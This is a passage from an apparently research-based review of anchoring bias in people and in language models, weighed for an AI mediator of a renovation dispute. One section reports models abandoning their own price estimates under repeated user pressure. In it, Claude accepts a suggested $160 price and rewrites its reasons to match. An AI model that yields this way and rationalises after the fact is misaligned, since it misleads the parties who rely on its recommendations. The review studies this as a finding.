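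The students' sentences varied more when the demands were further apart, which the averages do not show. When the demands were 30 months apart, the standard deviation of the sentences was between 14 and 21 months. When the demands had the same midpoint but were 126 months apart, it rose to between 28 and 31. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that most students followed either the prosecution or the defence rather than averaging the two figures. A defendant who answers an extreme demand with an extreme offer may therefore offset its effect on the average outcome but make any single outcome less predictable. To see whether a model's recommendations vary in the same way, a tester would have to report their spread over many runs as well as their median.

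Evidence from civil cases is less encouraging for defendants. Campbell and colleagues tried several defence strategies against a high demand, including a lower counter-figure, and none was effective. Jurors were no more likely to find against defendants who named a figure, though some lawyers worry that doing so amounts to admitting liability. Bystranowski and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations for defendants' counter-offers, based on only four results, and 0.82 for plaintiffs' demands.

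The most likely explanation for the difference is how far each side can move its demand. In the manslaughter case, the law sets a range of sentences, both sides stayed within it, and the researchers moved the two demands by equal amounts. In a claim for money, as in Armstrong's model, the defendant can't go below zero, but the plaintiff can keep asking for more.

### What jurors do in real deliberations

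Jurors observed in real cases appear more sceptical. In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries* (2011), Diamond, Murphy and colleagues examined the deliberations in 31 cases, involving 33 plaintiffs, in which the jury awarded damages. The jurors judged the attorneys' figures critically. They reacted worst to demands for pain and suffering, which many considered irrelevant and even outrageous. These demands influenced them less than requests for losses backed by more objective evidence. Diamond and colleagues conclude that extreme demands may not have much undue influence.

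This conflicts with the experiments less than it seems to. A juror can call a demand outrageous and still move towards it, just as most of the junior lawyers who rolled the dice called the number irrelevant and then moved towards it. Diamond and colleagues also checked the verdicts and found that they reflected the jurors' disapproval. But a verdict far below the demand is weak evidence that the demand failed. Chapman and Bornstein's jurors awarded only 9 percent of a $5 million demand, yet this was twelve times what jurors awarded when the demand was $20,000. An observer in the room would have seen the jurors reject the $5 million demand, but would have had no second group to compare them with.

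The comparison between kinds of loss has a similar problem. Suppose a plaintiff has $80,000 of hospital bills, the attorney asks for $80,000, and the jury awards $80,000. The jury may have added up the bills, so the match doesn't show that the request influenced the award. Pain and suffering comes with no bills, so requests and awards have less reason to match, even if demands influence jurors equally for both kinds of loss.

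Still, real deliberation differs from the laboratory in ways that could weaken anchoring. Jurors have heard the witnesses, they are awarding real money, and a juror who starts from the demand has to defend that figure to the others. Attorneys also choose demands they think a jury will tolerate, so the observed cases are unlikely to include demands as extreme as a billion dollars for an ordinary injury. Because the study covers only juries that awarded damages, it leaves out any plaintiff who lost the whole case by demanding too much.

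Richer case materials alone don't seem to explain the gap. In the studies with a no-anchor group, Bystranowski and colleagues found a somewhat smaller effect with long written files (0.43 standard deviations) than with short ones (0.55), but the largest effect with audio or video recordings of mock trials (1.10). The last figure averages only ten results, and none of these differences is firmly established.

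The jurors may have had good reason to distrust demands for pain and suffering. Scarce evidence makes the reader more uncertain, but it also gives attorneys more freedom to exaggerate. If the standard deviations for the reader's uncertainty and for exaggeration both triple in the Bayesian benchmark, the weight on the demand stays at 0.1. If the one for exaggeration more than triples while the other only triples, the weight should fall.

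Laboratory experiments are probably a closer comparison for an AI mediator than court observation. A single model answers from written submissions, much as a participant in an experiment does, and has no jurors to argue with.

### Human results as a test for AI mediators

Anchors have a large effect on people on average, though smaller than the published studies suggest. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 93 results from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations when the comparison group saw no anchor and 0.91 when it saw a lower one. They found signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the two averages to 0.40 and 0.62.

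Later work outside the law suggests a similar discount. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) examined 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell. Early results in that field were strong, but later ones were weaker and less consistent. *50 Years of Anchoring*, a preprint of the large general meta-analysis, adds a pre-registered study of 1,968 people. The meta-analysis found that anchoring was weaker or absent when the number was random, or when people had relevant knowledge or an incentive to be accurate. The effect of dice on sentencing is therefore less certain than the effect of a party's demand, which is the one that matters in mediation.

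Standard deviations are a poor way to compare people with models. Among people, they measure how much individuals disagree, but a model given the same prompt a hundred times may give nearly the same answer each time, so even a trivial shift could amount to several standard deviations. The logarithmic index avoids this problem. Suppose an AI mediator recommends $100,000 when the homeowner demands $200,000. If the homeowner demanded $500,000 instead, the recommendation would rise to about $117,000 at the Ohio judges' index for the figure from the court television show (0.17), $143,000 at the law students' index for the prosecution's demand (about 0.39), and $151,000 at the index for Chapman and Bornstein's jurors between $20,000 and $5 million (0.45).

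A tester could then raise the demand to $5 million and to $500 million. Researchers disagree about whether people keep moving upwards in smaller and smaller steps or at some point turn against the claimant. Bystranowski and colleagues found the largest effects for medium anchors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Extreme figures can also look weaker when effects are measured in standard deviations, because they make people's answers vary more. A model would do worse than the mock jurors if it kept raising its recommendation in proportion to the demand, and better if it returned to its independent estimate.

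The closest equivalent to expertise in a model is greater capability or legal training. If models resemble lawyers, a demand will move the more capable or legally trained ones only slightly less than the others, and they will defend their recommendations with more confidence. A well-argued recommendation would therefore not be evidence that the demand had no influence on it.

Finally, the tester could lower the contractor's offer and swap the order of the submissions. If the model matched the law students, its recommendation would fall about as much for each dollar cut from the contractor's offer as it rises for each dollar added to the homeowner's demand. Its recommendations would also vary more from run to run as the two figures moved apart, and would be the same whichever submission came first.

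## Estimation experiments: how stray numbers move language models

The simplest test of anchoring in a language model copies experiments that psychologists ran on people. The experimenter shows the model a number, asks it to estimate some quantity, and checks whether the estimate follows the number. These experiments differ from mediation in that the questions are only a sentence or two long, most have an answer anyone could look up, and nobody profits from a higher estimate. But they are easy to repeat hundreds of times, so they can show which conditions make a model more susceptible to anchoring, and a case file may contain the same conditions.

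### From GPT-3.5 to the first reasoning models

In an early study, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) 62 questions, 30 times each. Only 11 of the 162 differences they compared went against the anchor, whereas chance alone would have produced about 80. The anchors also shifted the stronger models' answers, and simple instructions did not prevent this. However, many of the hints were relevant facts or the predictions of named people. A model whose answer moves towards an expert's forecast may simply be using the forecast as evidence, so the study doesn't show how much of the movement was a mistake. All three models are also long out of date.

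*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) distinguishes more clearly between numbers that are relevant to the question and numbers that aren't. Its dataset, SynAnchors, has 100 questions. Annotators wrote a few examples, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated many more in the same pattern. The annotators then kept those whose answers common models were unlikely to know and looked up the true values.

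Sixty of the questions follow the two-step procedure of Jacowitz and Kahneman. For example, the model first answers whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the number in the same conversation. The other 40 open with an unrelated statement. For example, the model might read that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then have to estimate a pelican's weight in kilograms.

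Huang and colleagues ran most models 100 times in each condition. For the two-step questions, they used the absolute value of the anchoring index. They counted a question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4, the bottom of the range they give for people. The unrelated statements had no high and low versions, so the researchers compared answers with and without the statement, and counted a question as anchored if the difference was significant and averaged more than 20 percent. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

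| Model | Average index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% | 25% |
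| Qwen3-235B (reasoning on) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% | 22% |

Larger models did better than small ones, and the two reasoning models did best. The best model in the table barely responded to slot machines, but even the reasoning models' answers still moved on about a third of the two-step questions. A party's demand is more like the 2,500 fjords than the slot machine, because it is a possible answer to the question the mediator has to settle.

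The two measures also have flaws that probably make the small models look worse than they are. Because the index has no sign, an answer that moves away from the anchor counts as anchoring. A model that gives erratic answers will exceed the 20 percent threshold even if the slot machine has no influence. The significance test screens out some of this noise, but it checks only whether the average answer changed, not whether it moved towards the number.

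Huang and colleagues credit reasoning with part of the improvement. They also found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the anchoring was mild. That could mean that reasoning weakens the anchor's effect, or that a weak anchor gives the model little to write about. The comparison between models is also inconclusive, because reasoning models differ from the rest in size and training too. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* avoided this problem by varying how much the same models reasoned, and found that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring.

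### The same number from two sources

In October and November 2026, Jhang tested much more recent models, labelling the same number as random in one prompt and as reliable in another. The experiment used 50 questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones. Jhang set the anchors at one and a half times the true value and at the true value divided by one and a half, so the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one. If the true value were 900, the anchors would be 1,350 and 600. Each answer came from a fresh conversation, so the other versions of the question could not affect it.

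The table gives the average logarithmic anchoring index under each description. The last column shows how much the reliable label added.

| Model | Random number | Reliable source | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
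| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 (−1.29 to 1.10) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) |

With the reliable label, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were typically 42 percent higher after the high anchor than after the low one (an index of 0.43), and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were typically 49 percent higher (an index of 0.49).

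These two models barely responded to random numbers, but they may have known many of the answers. In a trial run on ten other questions with no anchors, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the true value 80 percent of the time and Sonnet 5.5 did so 70 percent. Jhang had planned for this problem and treated the anchoring results for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings as descriptive only.

The same trial run suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol moved away from some correct answers towards a wrong figure because the source was labelled reliable. Suppose it could also answer 80 percent of the main questions correctly without the source, and the source had no effect on those answers. The remaining 20 percent would then need an average index above 2 to produce the overall 0.43, but a model that simply copied the source would score only 1. In the renovation dispute, if the surveyor's report gives only the $160,000 total, the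 surveyor's signature is much like Jhang's label, and a model that is unaffected by random numbers may still give that total a good deal of weight.

Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 suggests that it copied random numbers almost outright, but the 95 percent interval runs from −0.23 to 2.23, which includes no effect. The model also appeared to move away from numbers labelled reliable, which would be strange for a model that copies random ones. A few extreme answers could explain both results. One answer that is too high by a factor of a thousand, perhaps because of a mistake with units, adds about 8.5 to the index for its question and 0.17 to the average over all 50. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's average index under the random description fell to 0.34, but that change was also well within the noise. The result is better evidence that a small model is erratic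 than that it is strongly anchored. The interval for gpt-oss-120B is nearly as wide, so its average near zero does not show that it resists anchoring.

Jhang ran Gemini 3.8 Flash with two levels of reasoning, which allows a comparison that SynAnchors did not. With little reasoning, the model's estimate moved about a fifth of the way towards the reliable source, and with more reasoning it hardly moved. The two intervals overlap, so this is only a hint of a difference. The extra reasoning may have helped the model work out a factual answer for itself, which would be harder to do for the value of a botched renovation.

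A demand falls between Jhang's two descriptions. It comes from someone who knows the house but wants the money, so a sensible reader would give it more weight than a random number and less than a reference work. A tester could add this case by attributing the figure to someone who gains from a higher answer. The anchors would also need a wider range, because the homeowner's $500,000 is more than five times the independent estimate of $90,000, while Jhang's anchors were never more than one and a half times the true value.

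Jhang also left out the SynAnchors questions closest to a mediator's work. Of the 60 two-step questions, 19 had no factual answer because they concerned matters such as personal preferences, bargaining and compensation. Anchors defined by the true value can't be set for these questions, so excluding them was reasonable, but it means the recent models were not tested on questions without a factual answer.

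*AnchorBench* (Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for anchoring in language models, makes a related distinction. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several ways a number can enter a prompt. In mediation, a demand is usually a plausible anchor, and it may reach the mediator through the homeowner's submission, the contractor's reply, or a summary of both. A model may resist the figure in one of these places but not in another.

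### Confidence, right or wrong

A stray number moves a model less when the model is confident in its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They took 50 factual questions from a public collection of anchoring experiments on people. For each question, they gave nine possible answers and calculated the probability the model assigned to each, instead of sampling written replies. One question was how old Gandhi was when he died, with options from 64 to 79. The prompt contained either the question alone or the question after a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on 64 or on 79.

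Owusu and Feldman defined a model's confidence on a question as the highest probability it gave to any option when there was no anchor. They measured its susceptibility by the total variation distance between its probabilities with and without the anchor:

total variation distance = ½ × the sum, over all options, of |probability with anchor − probability without anchor|

The distance is the share of probability that moves from some options to others. If a model gives 78 a probability of 0.6 without an anchor and 0.5 with one, and the missing 0.1 goes to 79, the distance is 0.1.

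Models moved less on questions where they were more confident. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with a decrease of about 0.04 in the distance. After controlling for confidence, the researchers found no detectable effect of how far the model's original answer was from the truth. The slot machine would move a model that was sure Gandhi died at 70 about as much as one that was equally sure of the correct answer, 78. The main findings held when the researchers extended the test to 99 questions.

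The link was stronger in models that had been trained further after learning to predict text, for example to follow instructions. Base models, which lack this further training, each showed the link too, though Qwen did only weakly. It almost vanished when the researchers pooled the base models, probably because a given level of confidence means different things in different base models. An AI mediator would almost certainly use a model with the further training, so its confidence should be a more useful warning sign than a base model's.

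None of these experiments asked a model to set damages, so applying them to claims such as pain and suffering is an inference. A $48,000 invoice for the bathrooms gives a model good reason to be confident about that part of the loss. If the family also claims for the distress of living in a hotel, no fact settles the amount, and the model might find $5,000, $20,000 and $50,000 about equally reasonable. The demand should therefore move its estimate for distress more than its estimate for the bathrooms. Bose's results are consistent with this, since gpt-oss-120B ignored anchors on general-knowledge questions but returned them almost unchanged when asked about invented quantities.

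The Bayesian benchmark would justify some of that extra movement. The inference could also fail if a model has picked up a firm habit from its training, such as awarding three times the medical bills, because the demand should then have less effect, as it does on any other confident answer. The defendant would be protected from the demand, but the award could still be wrong.

A developer could look for the vulnerable parts of a claim in advance by running the mediator many times on a file with no demands in it. If its figure for the bathrooms hardly varies but its figure for distress ranges over tens of thousands of dollars, a demand is likely to shift the distress figure more. This spread is not the same as Owusu and Feldman's measure of confidence, but the two should usually be correlated.

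Owusu and Feldman also found that high anchors had a stronger effect than low ones. In the instruction-tuned models, high anchors raised the average answer on 78 to 86 percent of questions, while low anchors lowered it on only 50 to 64 percent. If demands work the same way, the homeowner gains more by asking for too much than the contractor gains by offering too little, and the contractor also cannot offer less than zero. Among the German law students, however, the defence's demand moved sentences slightly more than the prosecution's did.

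The pattern may not hold for every model either. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, by Owusu, Feldman and Sarah Wiegreffe, uses a similar slot-machine test with 100 questions. In three of its four models, the high anchor moved the average answer further than the low one did. The widest gap was in an instruction-tuned Qwen model, where the high anchor shifted the average by 20 percent of the range of options and the low anchor by 14 percent. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the low anchor had the larger effect, at 6 percent compared with 2 percent for the high anchor.

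### Looking for the pull in the prompt and in the network

These experiments show that a number changes the answer, but not how. To study this, Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, split prompts modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune into four parts: a sentence about the wheel, a comparison, the question itself, and the anchor. Valencia-Clavijo ran all 16 combinations on six small or old models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and recorded the probability each model gave to every answer from 0 to 100 percent. The anchor's contribution to an answer, called its Banzhaf value in game theory, is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each combination of the other parts.

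Most models gave higher answers after a high anchor than after a low one. The anchor's measured contribution did not always rise too, even in some models whose answers shifted substantially. This may be due more to the method than to the models. Valencia-Clavijo compares the average contribution over all 101 answers, so an anchor that makes high answers likelier and low answers less likely could leave the average unchanged. Removing the anchor also leaves the prompt with a wheel that "landed on" nothing, so part of the measured contribution could be the model's reaction to a broken sentence.

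Other researchers have looked inside the network. A language model passes text through a series of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer has attention components, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward components, which process each word's information separately. In activation patching, the researcher records the model's internal values as it reads one prompt, then inserts some of them into a run on a different prompt. If the second run's answer changes to match the first's, those values were carrying the effect.

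Huang and colleagues patched Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions that had shown anchoring. On the two-step questions, the words "higher" and "lower" and the anchor itself affected the answer, but only in the first half of the layers, and no more than the words that named the subject. The model's first reply, that the true number was higher or lower, made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it happens while the model is still working out the basic meaning of the text.

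*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* suggests that this depends on the model. It covers base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each slot-machine prompt is compared with a version that replaces the number with a row of Xs, which keeps the sentence intact. The researchers scored every connection between components by how much it seemed to reduce the correct option's lead over the anchor. The important connections were mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models.

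To check the scores, the researchers kept the top-ranked connections as they were without the anchor and ran everything else as if the anchor were present. In the base Qwen model, keeping 5 percent of the connections this way restored 92 percent of the lead that the correct answer had lost because of a low anchor. The same share restored only 41 percent in the instruction-tuned Llama model, so the effect is not always concentrated in so few connections.

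Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top connections within a model, and the connections found with one kind of anchor worked nearly as well for the other, so a model seems to use much the same route whether a stray number pulls its answer up or down. Further training changes the route. When the researchers tested the instruction-tuned Qwen model's most important connections in the base model, the restored share fell from 92 percent to 29 percent. A developer who blocked the effect inside a mediator's model would have to check the fix again after every update.

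Some of the pull may be copying. In a follow-up experiment by Jhang, four models worked out probabilities from short problems that contained several percentages. When the models answered on a scale from 0 to 100, 31 percent of responses repeated one of those percentages. On a scale from 0 to 13, fewer than 1 percent did, but the average error rose by about 7 percentage points. Although these percentages were part of the problem and not stray anchors, the result suggests that asking a mediator for hours of repair work instead of dollars might not improve its estimate, even though it would make it hard for the model to repeat the homeowner's $500,000.

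Finding where an effect travels also does not explain why it occurs. An early layer could pass on the anchor because the anchor activates related facts, because it distorts the scale, or because the model treats its presence in the prompt as a sign that it is relevant. The patching studies used small open-weight models and brief questions, while a mediator reads a long file and writes out its reasons. They also did not test whether the connections that carry the slot machine's number also carry useful numbers, which matters a great deal for a remedy. If they do, blocking them would weaken the pull of the $500,000 demand but make the mediator worse at reading the $48,000 invoice.

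## Judging, pricing and bargaining experiments with language models

Other experiments give language models work closer to a mediator's, such as grading a text, setting a price or deciding between two parties. A search of recent preprints found no experiment that varies a claimant's demand and records the sum a model then awards or proposes. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) is a related benchmark for predicting what the European Court of Human Rights awards for non-financial harm. It warns that several awards may be legally defensible on the same facts, so a model that misses the Court's figure hasn't necessarily made a mistake. An experiment that varied the demand would avoid this problem, because it would compare two answers to the same file and neither would have to be correct.

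### An earlier score on the same text

Many companies use language models to grade text, and a grade from an earlier round can stay in the prompt when the model grades a revised version. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the old grade affects the new one. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 competent but unexceptional texts, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

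The plain version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. A second version added a note that the text was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew this score at random from 0 to just under 4, but the prompt presented it as a genuine evaluation. They ran each combination 100 times at each of four settings for the randomness of the model's replies, for a total of 192,000 attempts.

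The table compares the third version with the plain one.

| Model | Change in average score (95% interval) | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 |
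| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038) | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, though two of them only slightly. More capable models were not clearly less affected, since the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 changed most. The effect was also not clearly smaller when the model could check the work. A model can check both code review and factual answers, but the effect was weakest for code review (−0.05) and strongest for factual answers (−0.34).

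The prior score may not explain all of the effect, because the third version also included the revision note and the attempt number, and a text on its fourth attempt may look like one that keeps failing. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's average score for one piece of creative writing fell from 5.00 to 4.80 with the revision note alone, and to 4.36 with the full set of details.

The same examination suggested that the presence of a prior score mattered more than its size. The researchers set the prior score at 1, 2, 3 or 3.9 and recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 gave to each possible first digit of its own score. Without a prior score, the probability was 93 percent for a 5 and 7 percent for a 4. With any of the four prior scores, the probability of a 4 rose to practically 100 percent. Perhaps all four had the same effect because each implied that somebody had already failed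 the text.

If demands worked like this, the homeowner would gain by naming a figure but gain nothing more by naming a larger one. A tester who compared a $200,000 demand with a $500,000 one would get an anchoring index of 0 and might wrongly conclude that demands have no effect. To detect the effect, the tester needs a third version of the file with no demand.

The size of a demand may well matter more than this finding suggests, because the finding comes from one model and one text and concerns only the first digit. An average of 4.36 means that GPT-4.1 was also giving decimals, which could have risen with the prior score without changing the first digit. On another text, a summary about relativity, each extra point on the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by 0.27 on average, which is an anchoring index of 0.27. On that trend, a prior score of 1 would lower the summary's new score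 by about 0.8 points, while a prior score of 3.9 would barely lower it.

The prior scores were also never extreme. They were between 0 and 4 on a scale that stopped at 5, and each was a believable grade for a mediocre text. A demand has no upper limit, and asking for $5 million over a $240,000 renovation conveys something different from asking for $200,000. Results from such scores can't show whether the larger demand would move the model's figure further, move it no further, or make the model distrust the homeowner.

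The researchers found a similar effect when the anchor was a verdict instead of a number. A company's older classifier had judged whether 441 messages complied with the company's rules, and people had supplied the correct labels. Of the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 classified 21.6 percent correctly when it saw no earlier verdict, but only 11.3 percent when the prompt included the revision details and the classifier's incorrect label. The researchers made up a wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong answer on 17 of them when it saw the made-up label.

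An AI mediator would be in the same position as a model shown an earlier grade or verdict if it saw a draft recommendation from an earlier round or from another system. A party's demand deserves less trust than an earlier grade or verdict, which appears to come from a neutral evaluator.

### Suggested prices, from plausible to absurd

The best evidence on extreme figures comes from Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*. They asked two small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to set the launch price of a premium T-shirt. Their brief gave the unit cost ($12), the target profit margin and competitors' prices, which ran from $40 to $95 for premium shirts and from $100 to $180 for luxury ones. Without any suggestion, Claude's average price was $63.71 and GPT's was $56.97.

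The researchers then added a sentence suggesting a price, attributed to an intern, a colleague, a manager, a consulting firm, McKinsey, an unnamed earlier analysis or another language model. They ran each combination of source and price 300 times. They scaled the moderate suggestions to each model's usual price, so these differ slightly between the two models.

| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Change in Claude's average price | Change in GPT's average price |
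|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 | −$5.26 |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | −$8.30 |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | −$4.51 |
| $65 / $58 | +$0.49 | +$3.55 |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | +$11.42 |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | +$17.76 |
| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 |

As the suggested price rose, both models' prices first moved towards it and then fell back. GPT's price moved 88 percent of the way to a suggestion of $70, 54 percent of the way to $90 and 12 percent of the way to $160. At $1,000 it was still about 10 percent above normal, while Claude's had almost returned to its starting point. This pattern roughly matches the Bayesian benchmark for a reader who allows for wild exaggeration. The models also did better than Chapman and Bornstein's mock jurors, whose awards were no lower for a demand of $1 billion than for one of $5 million.

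Some of the change in GPT's answers came from the mere mention of a price. When someone suggested $58, GPT's own median, its average rose by $3.55, though about a dollar of this could be movement towards the suggestion, because the average had been slightly below the median. Measured from this higher average, the suggestions of $47 and $70 shifted GPT's answers by almost the same amount in opposite directions.

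If an AI mediator behaved like GPT-5.4 Mini, the homeowner would do best to exaggerate moderately. The suggestion that raised GPT's price the most, by 31 percent, was $90, or 1.6 times its usual price. In the renovation dispute, where the independent estimate is $90,000, this corresponds to a demand of about $142,000 and a recommendation of about $118,000. A demand for $500,000 is 5.6 times the estimate, between the experiment's two largest suggestions, which raised GPT's price by 22 and 10 percent. The $142,000 demand would also be harder to challenge because it is below the surveyor's figure of $160,000.

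Both models could identify $160 as too high because the brief listed the prices of comparable shirts, but a claim for distress comes with no such list. Cohen and Hage-Youssef repeated the experiment with vaguer or shorter briefs and found that the suggestions had much the same influence. However, they tested only the three middle suggestions, and the shorter brief kept the competitors' prices. It is therefore unclear whether a model would still reject an absurd figure if the file gave no indication of a normal amount.

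At moderate suggested prices, the source of the suggestion affected Claude's price more than GPT's. An intern's suggestion of $78 raised Claude's price by $5.17, and McKinsey's raised it by $8.46. A suggestion of $70 moved GPT's price by about $11, whether it came from an intern or a consultant. At $90, however, McKinsey's suggestion added $21.28 to GPT's price and the intern's added $12.94. But all seven sources were presumably trying to help the user find the right price. Unlike the homeowner, none of them would receive the extra money, and nobody on the other side suggested a lower figure.

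### Pushing back after the first recommendation

Mediation often takes several rounds, so a party can react to the first recommendation. Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested a similar situation. They let the model set its own price, then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and gave the suggested price and its source. If the model did not adopt that price, they repeated the suggestion up to four more times in firmer language.

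Claude adopted the suggested figure far more often after a challenge than when the figure was in the first prompt. After one challenge, it adopted exactly $78 in 97.5 percent of conversations and exactly $100 in 64 percent, whereas in the first experiment it had named exactly $100 in only 0.1 percent of its answers. It adopted $160 in 13 percent of conversations after one challenge and in 83 percent by the end, but it never adopted $1,000. GPT adopted the suggestions less often. By the end, it had adopted $70 in 68 percent of conversations, $90 in 11 percent, and never $160.

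Claude also changed its reasons to suit the new price. In one conversation, it first recommended $48 as a competitive price for a premium basic shirt. After the user said an intern had suggested $160, it raised its price to $160 and moved the shirt into the luxury category. A mediator that did this would give the contractor an argument for a figure the homeowner had supplied.

Claude gave in to high suggestions more often than low ones, eventually accepting $160 in 83 percent of conversations but $10 in only 13 percent. This is possibly because selling a $12 shirt for $10 guarantees a loss, whereas someone might buy it for $160. The renovation dispute has a similar asymmetry. An offer below $48,000 conflicts with the bathroom invoice, but no single document rules out a large demand for distress. If this explanation is right, persistence would help the homeowner more than the contractor.

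In mediation, the contractor would also see the recommendation and could object to it. In the experiment, only the model's own client applied pressure. If two parties pressed the model in opposite directions, their pressure might cancel out, or the model might side with whoever wrote last.

### High openings and hard bargaining

Language models that bargain with each other also respond to high opening figures. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from online classified advertisements. Each side had a target price. In one condition, the researchers explained anchoring to the seller and told it to open above its target, without saying by how much. They ran 322 negotiations per condition.

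The instruction raised the agreed price by about 27 percent of the gap between the buyer's and seller's targets when both sides were GPT-4o, 38 percent when they were GPT-4, and 44 percent when they were Llama 3. These percentages are converted from the researchers' utility scale. For an apartment with a seller's target of $2,550 and a buyer's target of $1,530, 27 percent would be about $275.

Some of this came from the seller conceding less after its opening offer. In one negotiation over that apartment, the seller without the instruction opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. With the instruction, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450, so the opening rose by $200 and the final price by $300. A single example proves little, but telling a model to gain an advantage may well make it bargain harder throughout the conversation.

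Takenami and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. They had o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, play the buyer against a GPT-4o seller. o1 got better prices than GPT-4o did as the buyer in every condition, but it lost just as much to a high opening price (28 percent of the gap). It lost less than GPT-4o when the prompt warned the buyer about the tactic and suggested ways to respond.

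As buyers, GPT-4o and Llama 3 paid more after high openings but gave slightly higher satisfaction ratings on a questionnaire designed for human negotiators, perhaps because they had won a larger discount. If people react similarly, a contractor who talks a $500,000 demand down to $130,000 may be pleased with the result even though the evidence supports $90,000. The parties' satisfaction is therefore a poor check on whether a demand has inflated the settlement.

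Like human negotiators, these buyers were parties to the deal and had a reason to concede. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a neutral mediator. In its simulation, *AgentMediation*, language models play both the parties and the mediator in 330 real civil disputes from China. The mediator hears both sides, proposes a solution, lets the parties bargain over it and then gives a final version, which each party accepts or rejects.

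In the default setting, 82 percent of the mediations ended in agreement. When the researchers told one party to compete, which meant putting its own interests first and showing little concern for the other side, agreement fell to 29 percent. When every party competed, it fell to 11 percent. The parties' average satisfaction also fell, and a model rated the risk of litigation higher.

These results don't show whether the hard bargainers gained, because the main outcome measures (agreement, satisfaction, consensus and litigation risk) don't record how much each side received. A competing party could do better in the few cases that settle and still be worse off on average. Suppose the homeowner would get $90,000 in a typical settlement and $70,000 from going to court, after costs. With an 82 percent chance of agreement, the claim is worth $86,400 on average. If competing reduces that chance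 to 29 percent, the average settlement would have to reach about $127,000 for the homeowner to do as well.

An extreme demand need not do as much harm, because the homeowner can ask for $500,000 and still be willing to accept $130,000. The simulation changed a party's whole attitude, including its willingness to settle, while a test of anchoring should change only the number. Chen and colleagues have built most of what that test requires. A tester could keep the parties' attitudes constant, vary the claimant's opening figure and record the sum in the mediator's first proposal.

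### Dice totals and past decisions

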